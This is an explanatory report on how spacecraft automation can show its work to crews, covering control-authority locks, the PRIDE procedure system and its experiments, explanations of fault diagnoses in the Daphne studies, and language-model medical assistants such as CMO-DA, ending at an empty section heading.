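5. A crewmate requests control of the same system to replace a pump. The software refuses, and shows him who has control and which settings conflict.
6. She releases control. The software puts the sensor back into service and resumes oxygen removal.

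The astronaut could have avoided the false readings by shutting down all the control software, but Schreckenghost and colleagues advise against this because it makes the return to automatic control harder. In their approach, reducing the software's autonomy limits its actions but not its monitoring. But here the oxygen sensor is offline, so the chamber would need a second one or a limit on how long the first could stay out of service.

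The water team used a time limit for a similar problem. When staff cleared the microbe tubes by hand, the pressure often fell far enough to trigger an automatic shutdown. The engineers added a control labelled "Purge By Staff" to the main display. For 20 minutes after someone selected it, the software still gave the low-pressure warning but did not shut anything down. The automatic shutdown then turned back on, even if the person had forgotten about it. A crew would also need a visible countdown so that the shutdown didn't return unexpectedly in the middle of the job.

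Martin and colleagues use a strict rule to prevent conflicts in the water system. A person can take control of a component only if nobody else controls that component, any part of it, or any larger system that contains it. If one engineer controls the filtering unit, another can work on the evaporator, but nobody can take control of the whole water system. A job that affects several subsystems, or the flow of water between them, locks all four subsystems. Calibrating a pressure sensor in the microbe unit would presumably lock all four, because the engineer has to disconnect that unit from the ones downstream.

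The rule blocks some jobs that would not interfere with each other. The researchers chose it because their models did not describe every effect of a manual job, and they found no disadvantage in the four jobs they had programmed. On a ship with hundreds of maintenance jobs, the rule could make people wait needlessly, and a crew that is often refused without good reason may start to ignore the system.

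Nothing in the water laboratory stopped an engineer without permission from walking up to a pump and switching it off. Martin and colleagues were wary of enforcing permissions strictly, because a lock on life support could stop someone from acting in an emergency. They were still building an override that would also notify the other people affected, although Schreckenghost and colleagues describe an override as already available. Until the override worked, the refusal message was mainly a warning, and a trained user could go ahead knowing what might conflict.

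The control software did not have to request control, so an engineer could receive permission for a job while the software was performing a critical operation on the same equipment. Martin and colleagues planned to make the software hold control authority as a person does. An astronaut who requested the oxygen system during such an operation would then get a refusal showing that the software was in control. She could wait for it to finish or override it, knowing what she would interrupt.

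## How can automated work be shown as steps the crew can follow?

Staff in the water laboratory needed extra displays to translate the control software's records into familiar terms. Several of the same engineers also worked on software that would need less translation. In *Procedures as a Gateway to Spacecraft Autonomy* (2006), Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost proposed writing procedures that either a person or a computer could carry out. Procedures are step-by-step instructions that astronauts and flight controllers already train on. If software follows the same steps, it takes only actions that a person could have taken, and a trained astronaut should recognise them.

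TRACLabs, the Texas company where the three engineers worked, turned this idea into a product called PRIDE. It has an editor for writing procedures, a web page for viewing them, and a program for carrying them out.

### One procedure for people and software

Apollo and Shuttle crews used paper procedures. *NASA Electronic Procedure Technology* (Wang, 2016) reports that the space station moved from PDF files to an electronic viewer that offers no automation, and that Orion uses an enhanced format based on the language used to write PRIDE procedures.

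*Adjustably Automated Ground Control Procedure Execution for ECLSS Systems*, by Kortenkamp, Bell and Schreckenghost, describes how a flight controller carries out an instruction in the station's format, such as checking that a power switch is closed. She has to follow a list of menu names to the right page on a separate display, find the reading and compare it with the text. PRIDE shows the live reading beside the instruction. To make this possible, each instruction includes the identifier of the reading or command it refers to, so software can also do the check itself.

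Most instructions send a command, check a reading, record a reading or wait for something to happen. Authors can combine them with conditions and loops, for example to repeat a step until the pressure falls.

Software also needs information that written procedures often leave out. Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues (2008), in *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, give the example of closing an isolation valve before opening a flow valve, where the second action depends on the first. Other steps are put in a particular order only because people find it easier to learn. Crews and controllers learn the difference in training, but for software, the procedure's author has to state what must be true before a step starts and what should be true when it ends. These conditions can also help the astronaut see what a step depends on.

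The person who writes a procedure marks each instruction as "manual only" or "automatable". An instruction may be manual only because no sensor can detect its result, or because a flight rule requires a person to make the decision. An automatable instruction can be assigned to a person or the software, and the crew can change the assignment before running the procedure. The 2008 version also had a middle setting, in which the software asked for consent before acting. The procedure already contains what both a person and the software need, so reassigning a step does not change the procedure, and NASA would not have to certify it again.

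Crews can use these settings to reduce particular risks. *Procedure Automation* (Schreckenghost, Bell and colleagues, 2018) describes some NASA operations in which a person must send every command, while software can check and record the readings. After replacing a sensor, an astronaut might do the normally automatic checks herself until she is satisfied that the new sensor behaves as the procedure specifies.

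### Starting a carbon dioxide unit

The following procedure is invented, but the display behaves as PRIDE's developers describe. On the ship bound for Mars, an astronaut has cleaned the reserve carbon dioxide unit's filter and wants to start the unit.

| | Instruction | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check that Unit 2 has power | Software |
| 2 | Check that the filter is in place | Astronaut, because there is no sensor |
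| 3 | Open the air inlet valve | Software |
| 4 | Check that the inlet valve is open | Software |
| 5 | Turn on the heater | Software, after the astronaut agrees |
| 6 | Wait until the bed is warm | Software |
| 7 | Record the cabin's carbon dioxide level | Software |

An astronaut starts the procedure. The software checks the power, and instruction 1 turns green. A coloured bar moves to instruction 2, where the software pauses because only a person can carry it out. The buttons in all other instructions are inactive, so she cannot turn on the heater by accident. She looks at the filter and marks the instruction as done, and the software resumes.

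The software sends the command to open the valve, but at instruction 4 the sensor still reads "closed". The software halts, marks both the instruction and the procedure as failed, and adds the event to a log at the bottom of the screen. The astronaut can see that the unit has power, the software sent the command, the valve reading did not change, and the heater is still off. If she had only an alarm reading "Unit 2 failed to start", she would have to find all this out herself.

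She can restart from instruction 3 to send the command again, skip the failed check or stop the procedure. She inspects the valve and finds it open, with a loose connector on the sensor, so she skips the check and restarts from instruction 5. She has set a breakpoint there, which appears as a small stop sign and holds the software until she gives permission. The skip applies only to this run, so the check will be back the next time someone starts the unit. The display also distinguishes skipped instructions from those marked as already complete, which would help a crewmate who took over halfway through.

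A breakpoint controls when the software acts. An author can also require a witness, who must judge the result of an action and approve it before the software moves to the next instruction. If the witness refuses, PRIDE treats the run as abnormal.

If the astronaut did the whole procedure by hand, she could follow the instructions in a different order, and PRIDE would warn her but not stop her. When the software runs the procedure, it follows the order on the screen, so the crew can predict its next action by reading the next line.

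The display covers the first level of the Army's transparency model well, showing what the software is doing, what it has done and what it will do next. It gives reasons only if the author wrote them in. It also shows little about consequences, such as how high the carbon dioxide would climb if the heater failed. Those would have to come from another display or from notes the author adds to the steps.

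### When the procedure no longer fits

Skipping one check was enough to get around the loose connector. But suppose an earlier attempt had left the unit half started, with the heater on and the valve shut. The procedure assumes the unit is off, so neither the software nor the astronaut can simply start at the first step.

Billman, Schereckenghost and Caddick (2016), in *Transfer at the Level of Human-Computer System*, ran two experiments in which participants used PRIDE to control simulated space station systems. The training and the software design covered only routine procedures. The researchers then gave participants problems in which the procedures' assumptions did not hold, so participants had to work out for themselves what to do.

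The researchers describe the result as "high though imperfect transfer", meaning that people usually managed to apply what they had learned to the new problems. They consider this noteworthy because people often find such transfer difficult. The result is encouraging for a Mars mission, where the most dangerous faults may be ones that nobody wrote a procedure for. One possible reason for the transfer is that a procedure made of separate, visible steps lets people reuse the steps that still apply. But the experiments treated the person and the software as a single system, so they do not show how much the display contributed. Imperfect transfer is also a more serious problem on a spacecraft, where a mistake with one valve can cause harm.

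### How much comes from the display, and how much from the automation?

PRIDE differs from station practice by putting readings and commands next to the instructions and by letting software carry them out. The first change seems to help a great deal even without the second.

Kortenkamp and colleagues timed a 15-step procedure for starting a simulated version of the station's carbon dioxide unit. It took about six and a half minutes with the station's viewer and separate displays, and about three minutes with PRIDE's combined display. Automation saved no further time, because the researchers had slowed the software so that a person could follow it and step in. This was a demonstration, and they do not report how many people took part.

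*Assessment of Alternative Interfaces for Manual Commanding of Spacecraft Systems* (Billman, Schreckenghost and Miri, 2014) describes a later experiment in which people did all the work by hand, using either PRIDE or a system like the station's. Schreckenghost and colleagues' 2018 paper gives the results for the 11 participants. PRIDE cut the average time by about half. Nobody using it made a command error, while all but one of the people using the station-style displays did. Eleven is a small group, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

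The benefits of automation therefore have to be measured against manual work in PRIDE, because a comparison with the station's tools would count gains from the layout as benefits of automation.

### Two weeks at a time in a sealed habitat

NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA) is a sealed habitat at Johnson Space Center where volunteers live through simulated missions. In *Habitat Automation*, TRACLabs describes a study of PRIDE during HERA's Campaign 2, which ran four two-week missions over eight months. Each mission had a different crew of four and simulated working days from a trip to a near-Earth asteroid.

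The crews used PRIDE to run simulated systems for removing carbon dioxide, controlling temperature and distributing power. The researchers compared doing a procedure entirely by hand with letting the software do part of it. Partial automation made people more efficient because they could do other tasks while the software worked. Error rates were low in both conditions, and lower with partial automation.

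TRACLabs' summary gives no times or error rates, so the size of these gains is unclear. When errors are rare, a difference between conditions can also be hard to distinguish from chance. For example, crews might make six errors by hand and three with automation over the same number of steps. Even if both methods were equally reliable, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time.

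HERA's strength is its realism, because the crews lived in the habitat and had other work to do, as a crew near Mars would. But they may not have been watching the software during the time they saved, and the summary does not cover what they knew about its actions when they came back to it.

### Manual, shared and supervised work

A later experiment measured this kind of knowledge directly. Schreckenghost, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Automating Procedural Work on Situation Awareness and Workload*, had 27 people run a simulated habitat on another planet using electronic procedures. They compared three ways of dividing the work:

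- **Manual:** the person performed every action.
- **Shared:** the software performed some actions in a procedure and the person performed the others.
- **Supervised:** the software performed the actions while the person oversaw it.

The researchers expected more automation to reduce both workload and situation awareness. They measured workload with the Bedford scale, the scale used in NASA's standard. For situation awareness, they adapted a method that normally involves asking people questions during the task, with the displays still in view. Someone who hasn't been following events takes longer to answer because they have to search the screen, so response time matters as well as accuracy.

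As expected, workload was highest for manual work, lower for shared work and lowest under supervision. But the speed and accuracy of the answers did not differ significantly among the three.

Of the 27 people asked, 15 (56%) preferred shared work, ten preferred supervised work, and two preferred manual work. This shows a clear preference for some form of automation, which 25 people (93%) chose, but not a clear preference for sharing over supervising. If people were evenly divided between those two options, a split of 15 to 10 or wider would happen by chance about four times in ten.

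### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

The evidence does not show that the software did people's work without making them less aware. The 2018 paper, which describes early results from the 27 participants, goes further than the evidence in saying that automation reduced workload "without a loss of situation awareness".

A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true difference were zero. If this would happen more than 5% of the time, researchers call the result not significant. The data are then compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a difference large enough to matter.

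The size of the difference the experiment could have missed depends on its *power*, the probability of getting a significant result when a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Participants chose among all three ways of working, which suggests that each person tried all three (a within-subjects design). If so, the power calculation for comparing any two is fairly simple.

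The size of the effect, *d*, is the average change in a person's score from one condition to the other, divided by the standard deviation of those changes (a measure of how much they vary from person to person). With *n* people, the smallest effect that the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) / √*n* = 2.80 / √27 = 0.54

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A correction for the small sample raises the result to about 0.56.

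Suppose the change in how long people take to answer a question with automation has a standard deviation of four seconds. The experiment would then have an 80% chance of detecting an average delay of about 2.2 seconds (0.56 × 4). If the true average delay were one second, the experiment would find a significant difference only about one time in four. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 128 people.

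The figure of 0.56 is also favourable. Adjusting for three comparisons, as is common, would raise it to about 0.66. If each person had used only one way of working, with nine people in each group, it would have been about 1.4, and the experiment could have missed even a very large loss of awareness.

Whether an undetected delay matters depends on the job. An astronaut with five hours to deal with rising carbon dioxide can spare two seconds, but one docking a spacecraft may not be able to. A more useful test would check whether the whole range of plausible delays falls below a maximum acceptable delay set in advance.

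The result is still useful because the researchers predicted a loss of awareness and did not find one, although some experiments with automated procedures in nuclear power plants have found that awareness falls. PRIDE may have prevented a large loss by showing the same steps whether a person or the software performed them. Participants may also have kept up because following the procedure was their main task. The developers wrote in 2018 that the current display suits people who are watching individual steps, and that people who do manual work while other procedures run automatically will need new designs. For example, an astronaut might repair a pump while the software starts a carbon dioxide unit.

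PRIDE's central idea is harder to judge. Schreckenghost, Milam and Billman (2014) hypothesized in *Human performance with procedure automation to manage spacecraft systems* that people and automation will work together better if designers base automated tasks on procedures written for people. Their study compared manual, partly automated and fully automated procedures, and the experiment with 27 people also varied the amount of automation. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to keep that amount the same and compare PRIDE's steps with another way of showing the work, such as a diagram or a list of events. TRACLabs staff took part in all of these studies, so a test by an independent group would provide stronger evidence.

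### Linking the steps to the day's schedule

A procedure shows an astronaut how far the software has got in one job, but she also needs to know how a delay in that job would affect the rest of her day. On the station, crews see their schedule in one program and their procedures in another. Karasinski, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Mission Timelines and Procedures to Enhance Situational Awareness in Human Spaceflight Operations*, report that the programs are connected only by a link to the procedure in each scheduled activity's description. The schedule might show that someone was due to start Unit 2 at 14:00, but not that the work had stopped at the fourth instruction.

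*Integrated Mission Operation Concepts for the Dream Chaser® Cargo System* (Gabbert, Devereaux and colleagues, 2021) describes a working connection between a schedule and procedures run in PRIDE software, built for the ground operators of an uncrewed cargo spaceplane. When an automated activity is due to start, its PRIDE procedure opens and begins. PRIDE then updates the schedule, where the activity changes colour and shows a progress bar. Operators can click on the activity to join the running procedure, and several people can follow it at once. PRIDE also stores how long each run took and uses this to estimate the time remaining.

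On a crewed ship, PRIDE's percentage complete could mislead the crew because PRIDE calculates it from the number of instructions. In the invented procedure, five of the seven instructions would be complete within minutes, so PRIDE would show 71% while the unit still needed 50 to 90 minutes to warm up. The estimate based on earlier runs would be more useful, although a new ship would have few of them.

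A procedure waits indefinitely at any instruction reserved for a person. If the procedure started by itself at 14:00 and nobody knew about the filter check, the unit would never start. The Dream Chaser schedule shows an activity as in progress, completed or aborted. PRIDE also reports when a procedure has paused or failed, and a crew would need to see those states on the schedule too. Automatic starts could also be dangerous if someone had her hands in the equipment, unless the software suspended the task while she worked.

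Karasinski and colleagues tested a mock-up of a similar link in Playbook, the planning tool that an astronaut used on the station. Nine people, some with experience of station operations, acted as flight controllers following an astronaut through a maintenance task. Besides the schedule, they could see live graphs, equipment states and progress through the task. All nine said the additions helped them follow the work, but they interpreted the new features differently.

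Some of the confusion came from words and colours. A label such as "on" is ambiguous for a hatch, so "closed" is better. Green is also ambiguous when the hatch is closed but the task requires it to be open. The researchers recommend showing the expected state next to the current one. In the Unit 2 procedure, instruction 4 would then read "Inlet valve: closed. Should be: open." The participants acted as controllers and used a mock-up for about 45 minutes each, so the study is better evidence about wording and layout than about how much the link would help a crew.

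When a procedure runs late, someone also has to reschedule the activities after it. Scheduling aids can mark the times when an activity would break a constraint, for example because another activity needs the same equipment. *Validation of Self-Scheduling Countermeasures in NASA's HERA Campaign 6* describes a study of how usable scheduling aids are, and how they affect a crew's performance and workload, when the crew has to manage its timeline without Mission Control.

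### Systems that have no procedure to show

PRIDE runs procedures whose steps someone has written in advance. It can choose which procedure to run based on current conditions, but it cannot change the steps or their order during a run. It is also unsuitable for responses needed within milliseconds. Schreckenghost and colleagues noted in 2008 that these belong in the flight software, since no crew could follow them one at a time.

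A planner that assembles existing procedures into a new sequence is an intermediate case. *Enhancing NASA's Procedure Representation Language* explores what such a planner would need, using the example of replacing a power converter on the outside of the station. Ground controllers have to shut down the old unit and power up the new one, and astronauts have to go outside to swap them. Each task in the plan could still be shown as steps that people know. But the planner chooses how to combine the tasks, so the crew would also need to see why one comes before another and what would change the order.

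Schreckenghost and colleagues suggested in 2018 that machine learning might eventually be used to adapt procedures or create new ones from observations of people at work. The crew could read such a procedure, but they would not have trained on it, so it would lack the familiarity that is one of the main advantages of showing automated work as steps.

A learned policy may have no steps. A neural network that points a spacecraft, for example, repeatedly turns sensor readings directly into commands. A list of those commands would be accurate but almost useless to an astronaut. Designers could make the network a single instruction in a procedure, such as "Point the antenna at Earth", with checks before and after. The crew would then see the goal and whether the network had reached it, but not how the network chose its commands.

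Another program could describe the network's behaviour as a series of steps, which would look like a PRIDE procedure. In PRIDE, though, the software carries out the same instruction that appears on the screen. The crew would have to trust that a description added afterwards matched what the network did.

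## How should a system explain a diagnosis or a recommendation?

Astronauts can't follow a diagnosis line by line on a screen, as they can a procedure, because it is a conclusion about something hidden, such as the inside of a valve, and software may reach it in a fraction of a second. They still have to decide whether to act on it. Removing the wrong part from a carbon dioxide unit wastes hours of work and perhaps a spare that the crew cannot replace.

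An explanation given after the fact should help an astronaut judge how likely the conclusion is to be right and decide what to check if she doubts it.

### How fault software finds one cause behind many alarms

One failure can set off many alarms because equipment shares power, cooling and data connections. A common way to trace the alarms to their source is to use a table of possible faults and the symptoms each would produce. In the invented table below, power supply A runs a cooling pump, a fan and a temperature sensor, and supply B runs a heater. One main line feeds both.

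| Possible fault | Pump alarm | Fan alarm | Temperature reading lost | Heater alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump motor | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fan motor | No | Yes | No | No |
| Temperature sensor | No | No | Yes | No |
| Power supply A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main power line | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the pump, the fan and the sensor all stop, but the heater keeps running. Only the row for supply A matches this pattern. A fault in the main line would have stopped the heater too, so the absence of a heater alarm is evidence against that fault.

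Three separate failures could produce the same pattern, but if each part has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day, and the failures are independent, all three will fail on the same day about once in a billion days. If supply A has the same chance of failing, it is a million times more likely to be the cause.

The software can use the same connections to work out what the crew has lost. Suppose supply A also feeds a backup pump that was switched off at the time. The backup raises no alarm because it wasn't running, but the crew can no longer use it. Shuttle pilots had to look up such consequences on reference cards, but software can list the backup pump as unavailable as soon as it identifies the fault.

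This kind of diagnosis is easy to explain because the display can show the comparison the software made. It might read: "Pump, fan and sensor stopped at 02:10. All three run on supply A. Heater, on supply B, still works." If an astronaut moved the fan to supply B last week and nobody updated the software's table of power connections, she will see the mistake at once. If the display showed only "Supply A failed", she would have no reason to question it.

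The 2012 simulation by Frank and colleagues included a NASA tool for diagnosing faults called Advanced Caution and Warning (ACAWS). It made the initial diagnosis, showed the source of the failure graphically and recommended a procedure for troubleshooting or recovery. In the runs without ACAWS, people had to work out the diagnosis from separate failure messages and choose a procedure themselves. Eight flight controllers supported each crew of a commander and three flight engineers, and some runs included several equipment failures.

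The full set of new tools reduced workload and made it easier for crew and controllers to coordinate. But lower workload is not evidence that the diagnoses were right, because a crew that accepts a wrong diagnosis also has less to do, at least at first. To judge the diagnoses and their explanations, researchers have to count how many faults people identify correctly.

### The Daphne experiments

Researchers have run a series of experiments with Daphne, a virtual assistant that helps astronauts identify and treat anomalies. Daniel Selva of Texas A&M University leads the work, which NASA's Human Research Program funded. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, 2022) describes the project, which aims to find guidelines for building similar assistants.

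The researchers first checked whether the assistant helped at all. *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, 2022) describes an experiment in which 12 participants each had one session with Daphne and one without, and had five anomalies to resolve in each session. They worked with a virtual model of the HERA habitat and followed the procedures that crews use there. With Daphne, they resolved more anomalies in less time and reported a lower workload.

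Participants' ratings of how well they understood the situation improved, but their overall situation awareness scores did not change significantly. Those scores came from the Situational Awareness Rating Technique, a questionnaire on which people rate their own awareness after the task, so a participant who has confidently misunderstood a fault can still get a high score.

Experienced people may gain less from Daphne. The show notes for TWiT's (2025) podcast interview with Selva describe big benefits in the laboratory but mixed results with experienced crews in a NASA analog. They list experience, trust and task complexity among the factors that affect how much the assistant helps. One plausible reason for the mixed results is that experienced people can already diagnose many of the faults, so advice saves them less work. Astronauts on a long mission would probably know some systems very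 well and others hardly at all, so the same crew member might need Daphne for one fault and not for the next.

The next experiments tested the effect of adding explanations to the assistant's advice. In *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022) gave participants simulated anomalies in two sessions. In one, the assistant, Daphne, gave a diagnosis and a recommendation without explanation. In the other, it also explained the diagnosis. The researchers compared participants' performance, trust, workload and situation awareness between the two sessions.

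*Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment that also varied how often the assistant was right. The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to an assistant with high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone again had one session with explanations and one without. The researchers recorded how many anomalies each person diagnosed correctly and how long this took, and used questionnaires for the other measures.

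Participants performed better with explanations and reported more trust, situation awareness and confidence in their answers. The performance gain is the most persuasive result because it does not rely on self-reports. The increase in trust is harder to interpret because more trust is useful only if the assistant is usually right.

The assistant's accuracy significantly affected performance, workload and confidence, but not trust or situation awareness. If participants' trust had been well calibrated, those with the least accurate assistant should have trusted it least. However, the groups were too small to conclude that participants could not tell a good assistant from a poor one.

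With ten people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in average trust between two groups only if the difference was at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. It was much better at detecting the effect of explanations, because all 30 people worked both with and without them.

Daphne's diagnosis is less certain when two causes fit the evidence almost equally well than when one fits far better than the rest. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of explaining both kinds of diagnosis.

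In one session, Daphne gave basic explanations, with likelihood expressed in words. In the other, it gave advanced explanations, with likelihood expressed in numbers and detailed justifications added. Each session had a balanced set of high- and low-uncertainty cases. The researchers measured performance, trust, satisfaction, confidence and how much people relied on Daphne's recommendations.

Results were significantly worse on every measure when uncertainty was high, and advanced explanations were particularly effective in those cases. This makes sense because a person can act on the word "likely" without much risk when there is one obvious candidate, but when two are close, they need to know how close and what distinguishes them.

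However, the advanced explanations both replaced words with numbers and added justifications. The numbers may have helped participants see that they should investigate further, or the justifications may have helped them choose the right cause. An experiment with four versions (words alone, numbers alone, words with justifications, and numbers with justifications) could separate these effects. The distinction matters to designers because a number takes a second to read and a detailed justification might take a minute.

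### Whether to repair or test first

A probability can change a decision, as in the invented case of the stuck valve. Either valve 3 has stuck or its position sensor has failed, and both faults fit the readings equally well, so the software can only compare how often each part fails. If valves of this type have stuck 11 times for every 9 sensor failures, there is a 55% probability that the valve is at fault and a 45% probability that the sensor is.

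Replacing the wrong part would waste three hours of the astronaut's time. Before replacing anything, she can spend 20 minutes opening a panel and watching the valve while the software commands it to move. We assume for now that this test always identifies the faulty part. She has to carry out the correct repair in either case, so only the extra time matters.

If *p* is the probability that the valve is at fault, replacing it immediately wastes, on average, (1 − *p*) × 3 hours. Testing first always adds a third of an hour.

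| Probability that the valve is at fault | Expected loss if she replaces it at once | Expected loss if she tests first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.35 hours | 0.33 hours | Test |
| 80% | 0.60 hours | 0.33 hours | Test |
| 89% | 0.33 hours | 0.33 hours | About equal |
| 95% | 0.15 hours | 0.33 hours | Replace |

A display that reads "Valve 3 likely stuck" could mean a 55% or a 95% chance that the valve is stuck. At 55%, the astronaut should test the valve first, because replacing it right away would take about an hour longer on average. At 95%, she should replace it right away, but testing first would take only about 11 minutes longer. If the display shows only the word "likely", she should therefore test, but over a long mission with many faults she would waste time on unnecessary tests.

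The choice also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If replacing the wrong part wasted ten hours instead of three, acting at once would waste an average of half an hour even at 95%, so she should test. A mistake that used up the only spare valve would be worse still, and hours would no longer be a good measure of the harm. A system that recommends "replace" or "test" should therefore show how much time and which parts it assumes each choice could use up, so that the crew can correct those assumptions.

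Suppose the test is imperfect and identifies the faulty part 90% of the time, whichever part it is. If the valve is 55% likely to be at fault, testing first would take an average of 0.63 hours, including the time lost to wrong results, and would still be much better than replacing the valve at once. At 95%, the test would be pointless because she would replace the valve whatever the result. Even if the test indicated the sensor, the valve would still be about twice as likely to be at fault.

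All of this depends on the system's probabilities being accurate. If it gives 95% for a hundred diagnoses and only 80 are right, the expected loss from acting at once is 0.60 hours, not 0.15, and she should have tested. Engineers can check the probabilities by grouping past diagnoses by stated probability and counting how many in each group were correct. A new ship will have few past diagnoses, so most checks would have to use simulated faults, and the probabilities may be less accurate for real ones.

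A probability is also more useful with a reason. Suppose the astronaut replaced the position sensor the day before, and judges that the chance that she fitted it wrongly makes a sensor fault three times as likely as the software assumed. The odds of 55 to 45 that the fault is in the valve become 55 to 135, so the probability of a valve fault falls from 55% to 29%. But she should make this adjustment only if the software has not already made it. A justification that reads "Both faults fit the readings. Estimate based on past failure rates" would give her good reason to think it hasn't.

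Some evidence from outside spaceflight suggests that people can combine a system's probabilities with their own knowledge. *Combining Uncertainty Information With AI Recommendations Supports Calibration With Domain Knowledge* describes an online experiment in which people identified plants and animals in pictures with advice from image-recognition software, which also gave its probability for each possible label. The probabilities helped people judge how much to rely on the advice when they had their own knowledge to add. But misidentifying a plant or animal in an experiment has little consequence, and people may handle probabilities differently when an alarm is sounding.

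### Different kinds of reasons

*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* defines three types of explanation, which the table applies to the carbon dioxide unit.

| Type | What it explains | Invented message |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | How sure the system is | Valve stuck 55%, sensor fault 45% |
| Feature attribution | Which observations led to the conclusion | Based mainly on the position reading and two commands without a response |
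| Contrastive | Why the system chose this conclusion over another | Valve fault, not a blocked pipe, because the pressure upstream is normal |

A contrastive explanation may be especially useful for troubleshooting because it shows an astronaut what to check. If she doubts that the pipe is clear, she can read the pressure gauge. But the explanation covers only the alternative that the designer or the software chose. If she suspects the sensor, learning why the software ruled out a blocked pipe does not help her, so she needs to be able to ask about a different alternative.

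These types can work well for some purposes and badly for others, so researchers need to measure several outcomes at once. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compared types of explanation in a dynamic simulator, measuring performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and which type people preferred. The simulator is an important difference from the Daphne experiments. When a situation keeps changing, a person who stops to read an explanation may miss something else, so an explanation that helps with a static fault could do harm in flight.

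People can easily prefer explanations that don't help them perform well. *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* reports an experiment on classifying images and text in which inductive explanations, which reason from particular cases to a general conclusion, were the most persuasive style. They persuaded people even when the AI was wrong. A designer who chose the style the crew found most convincing might therefore choose the one most likely to mislead them.

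Explanations can also be inaccurate. Software that matches alarms to a table can take the reason it displays straight from that table. A machine-learning system may combine hundreds of readings in ways that nobody can follow, so engineers use a second program to estimate which readings mattered. One method, LIME, makes small changes to the readings and fits a simple formula to the resulting changes in the diagnosis. Another, SHAP, calculates each reading's average contribution when it is added to different combinations of the others.

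*Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection* tested both methods on simulated faults in thrusters and in reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft. Both methods identified the relevant readings accurately for severe faults, but did worse as the faults became subtler and when the fault-detection software performed poorly.

A severe fault may be obvious to a crew without an explanation. Astronauts need more help with a thruster that is slowly losing power, as several of Starliner's did, but these explanations are least reliable for such faults. If a display gives every explanation in the same format, an astronaut cannot tell a well-founded one from a poor one. Engineers could measure how accurate the explanations are for faults of different severity, and have the display leave out the reasons, or mark them as doubtful,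 for faults below a certain severity.

### Language-model assistants in 2026

Language models generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from very large collections of writing. They can answer questions in ordinary language, so an astronaut could ask one to compare a valve fault with a sensor fault even if no designer had prepared that comparison. The best-documented language model for crewed spaceflight gives medical advice.

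NASA and Google built the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant (CMO-DA) to help astronauts diagnose and treat illness when they cannot reach doctors on Earth. The crew medical officer is the astronaut responsible for the others' care and may have little medical training. Google Cloud describes the first version as a proof of concept trained on spaceflight literature. According to *Intelligent Systems to Support Crew Health and Performance During Earth-Independent Medical Operations*, it consists of several specialised language models. One guides an untrained person through a kidney ultrasound, which could be important if the medical officer is the patient.

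The early version ran on Google's cloud service, which a ship near Mars could not use. *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts* (Tarre, 2026) reported in June 2026 that researchers at Johnson Space Center were testing an offline version on a ground computer that matches one aboard the space station. NASA's leadership has yet to evaluate the assistant for further use.

Jacobs describes the assistant's first round of tests in *NASA and Google developed an AI medical assistant to keep astronauts healthy*. Three physicians, one of them an astronaut, assessed it on three simulated cases. It scored 88% for diagnostic accuracy on an ankle injury, 80% on ear pain and 74% on flank pain (in the side, between the ribs and the hip). The physicians also judged how it took a patient's history, reasoned about the symptoms and recommended treatment. They used the Objective Structured Clinical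 Examination, a method for testing the skills of medical students and health workers.

The 74% comes from a panel's assessment of one simulated case, and flank pain can have many causes, so an astronaut with flank pain should not read it as the probability that her own diagnosis is correct. Three cases are too few to show how the assistant performs across the illnesses a crew might develop. In a NASA abstract on evaluating AI tools with this examination, Nelson calls for further work to refine the evaluation and address its limitations. If engineers have to use smaller models that fit a spacecraft's computers, they will need to repeat the tests, because the cloud version's scores may not apply.

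The published scores measure only the quality of the assistant's answers, while the Daphne experiments measured how well people diagnosed faults with an assistant's help. A comparable medical test would include cases in which the assistant was wrong and record whether astronauts noticed before treating the patient.

AIwire (2025) reports that CMO-DA uses references stored on board and saves each recommendation with a time stamp so that crews and doctors can review it later. If the display linked each piece of advice to a passage in one of those references, the medical officer could check whether the passage supported it.

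Neither feature shows the medical officer how likely a diagnosis is to be right. A real textbook passage about kidney stones supports a treatment for kidney stones, but it does not show that this patient has one. A language model can also produce "90% confident" as easily as any other text. Before a crew relied on that figure, engineers would need to confirm on known cases, as with the valve diagnosis, that about nine in ten diagnoses labeled "90% confident" were correct.

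Another project builds on CMO-DA. Infobae's *Google y la NASA desarrollan un robot* (October 2026) describes an experimental robot that would carry equipment and help astronauts with simple ultrasound scans. TechRadar's *Google is building NASA a robot doctor* reports that in early trials the robot found and moved a medical bag 85% of the time. An astronaut with severe back pain could ask the robot to fetch and prepare the ultrasound equipment, but the medical officer would examine the images and decide on treatment. The crew can't check a diagnosis as easily as they can see whether the robot has brought the right bag, which is a good reason to leave that decision with a person.

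In 2026, the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, began testing AI on the space station for a more modest job. *ИИ уже работает на МКС* ("AI is already working on the ISS") quotes the agency's deputy head for crewed programmes, Sergei Krikalev, as saying that the technology helps the crew write daily reports. This is a sensible place to start because cosmonauts can compare a draft with their own memory of the day. Success with reports would be little evidence about diagnosis, where the reader often cannot tell whether the answer is right.

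### A log of commands and a model's own account

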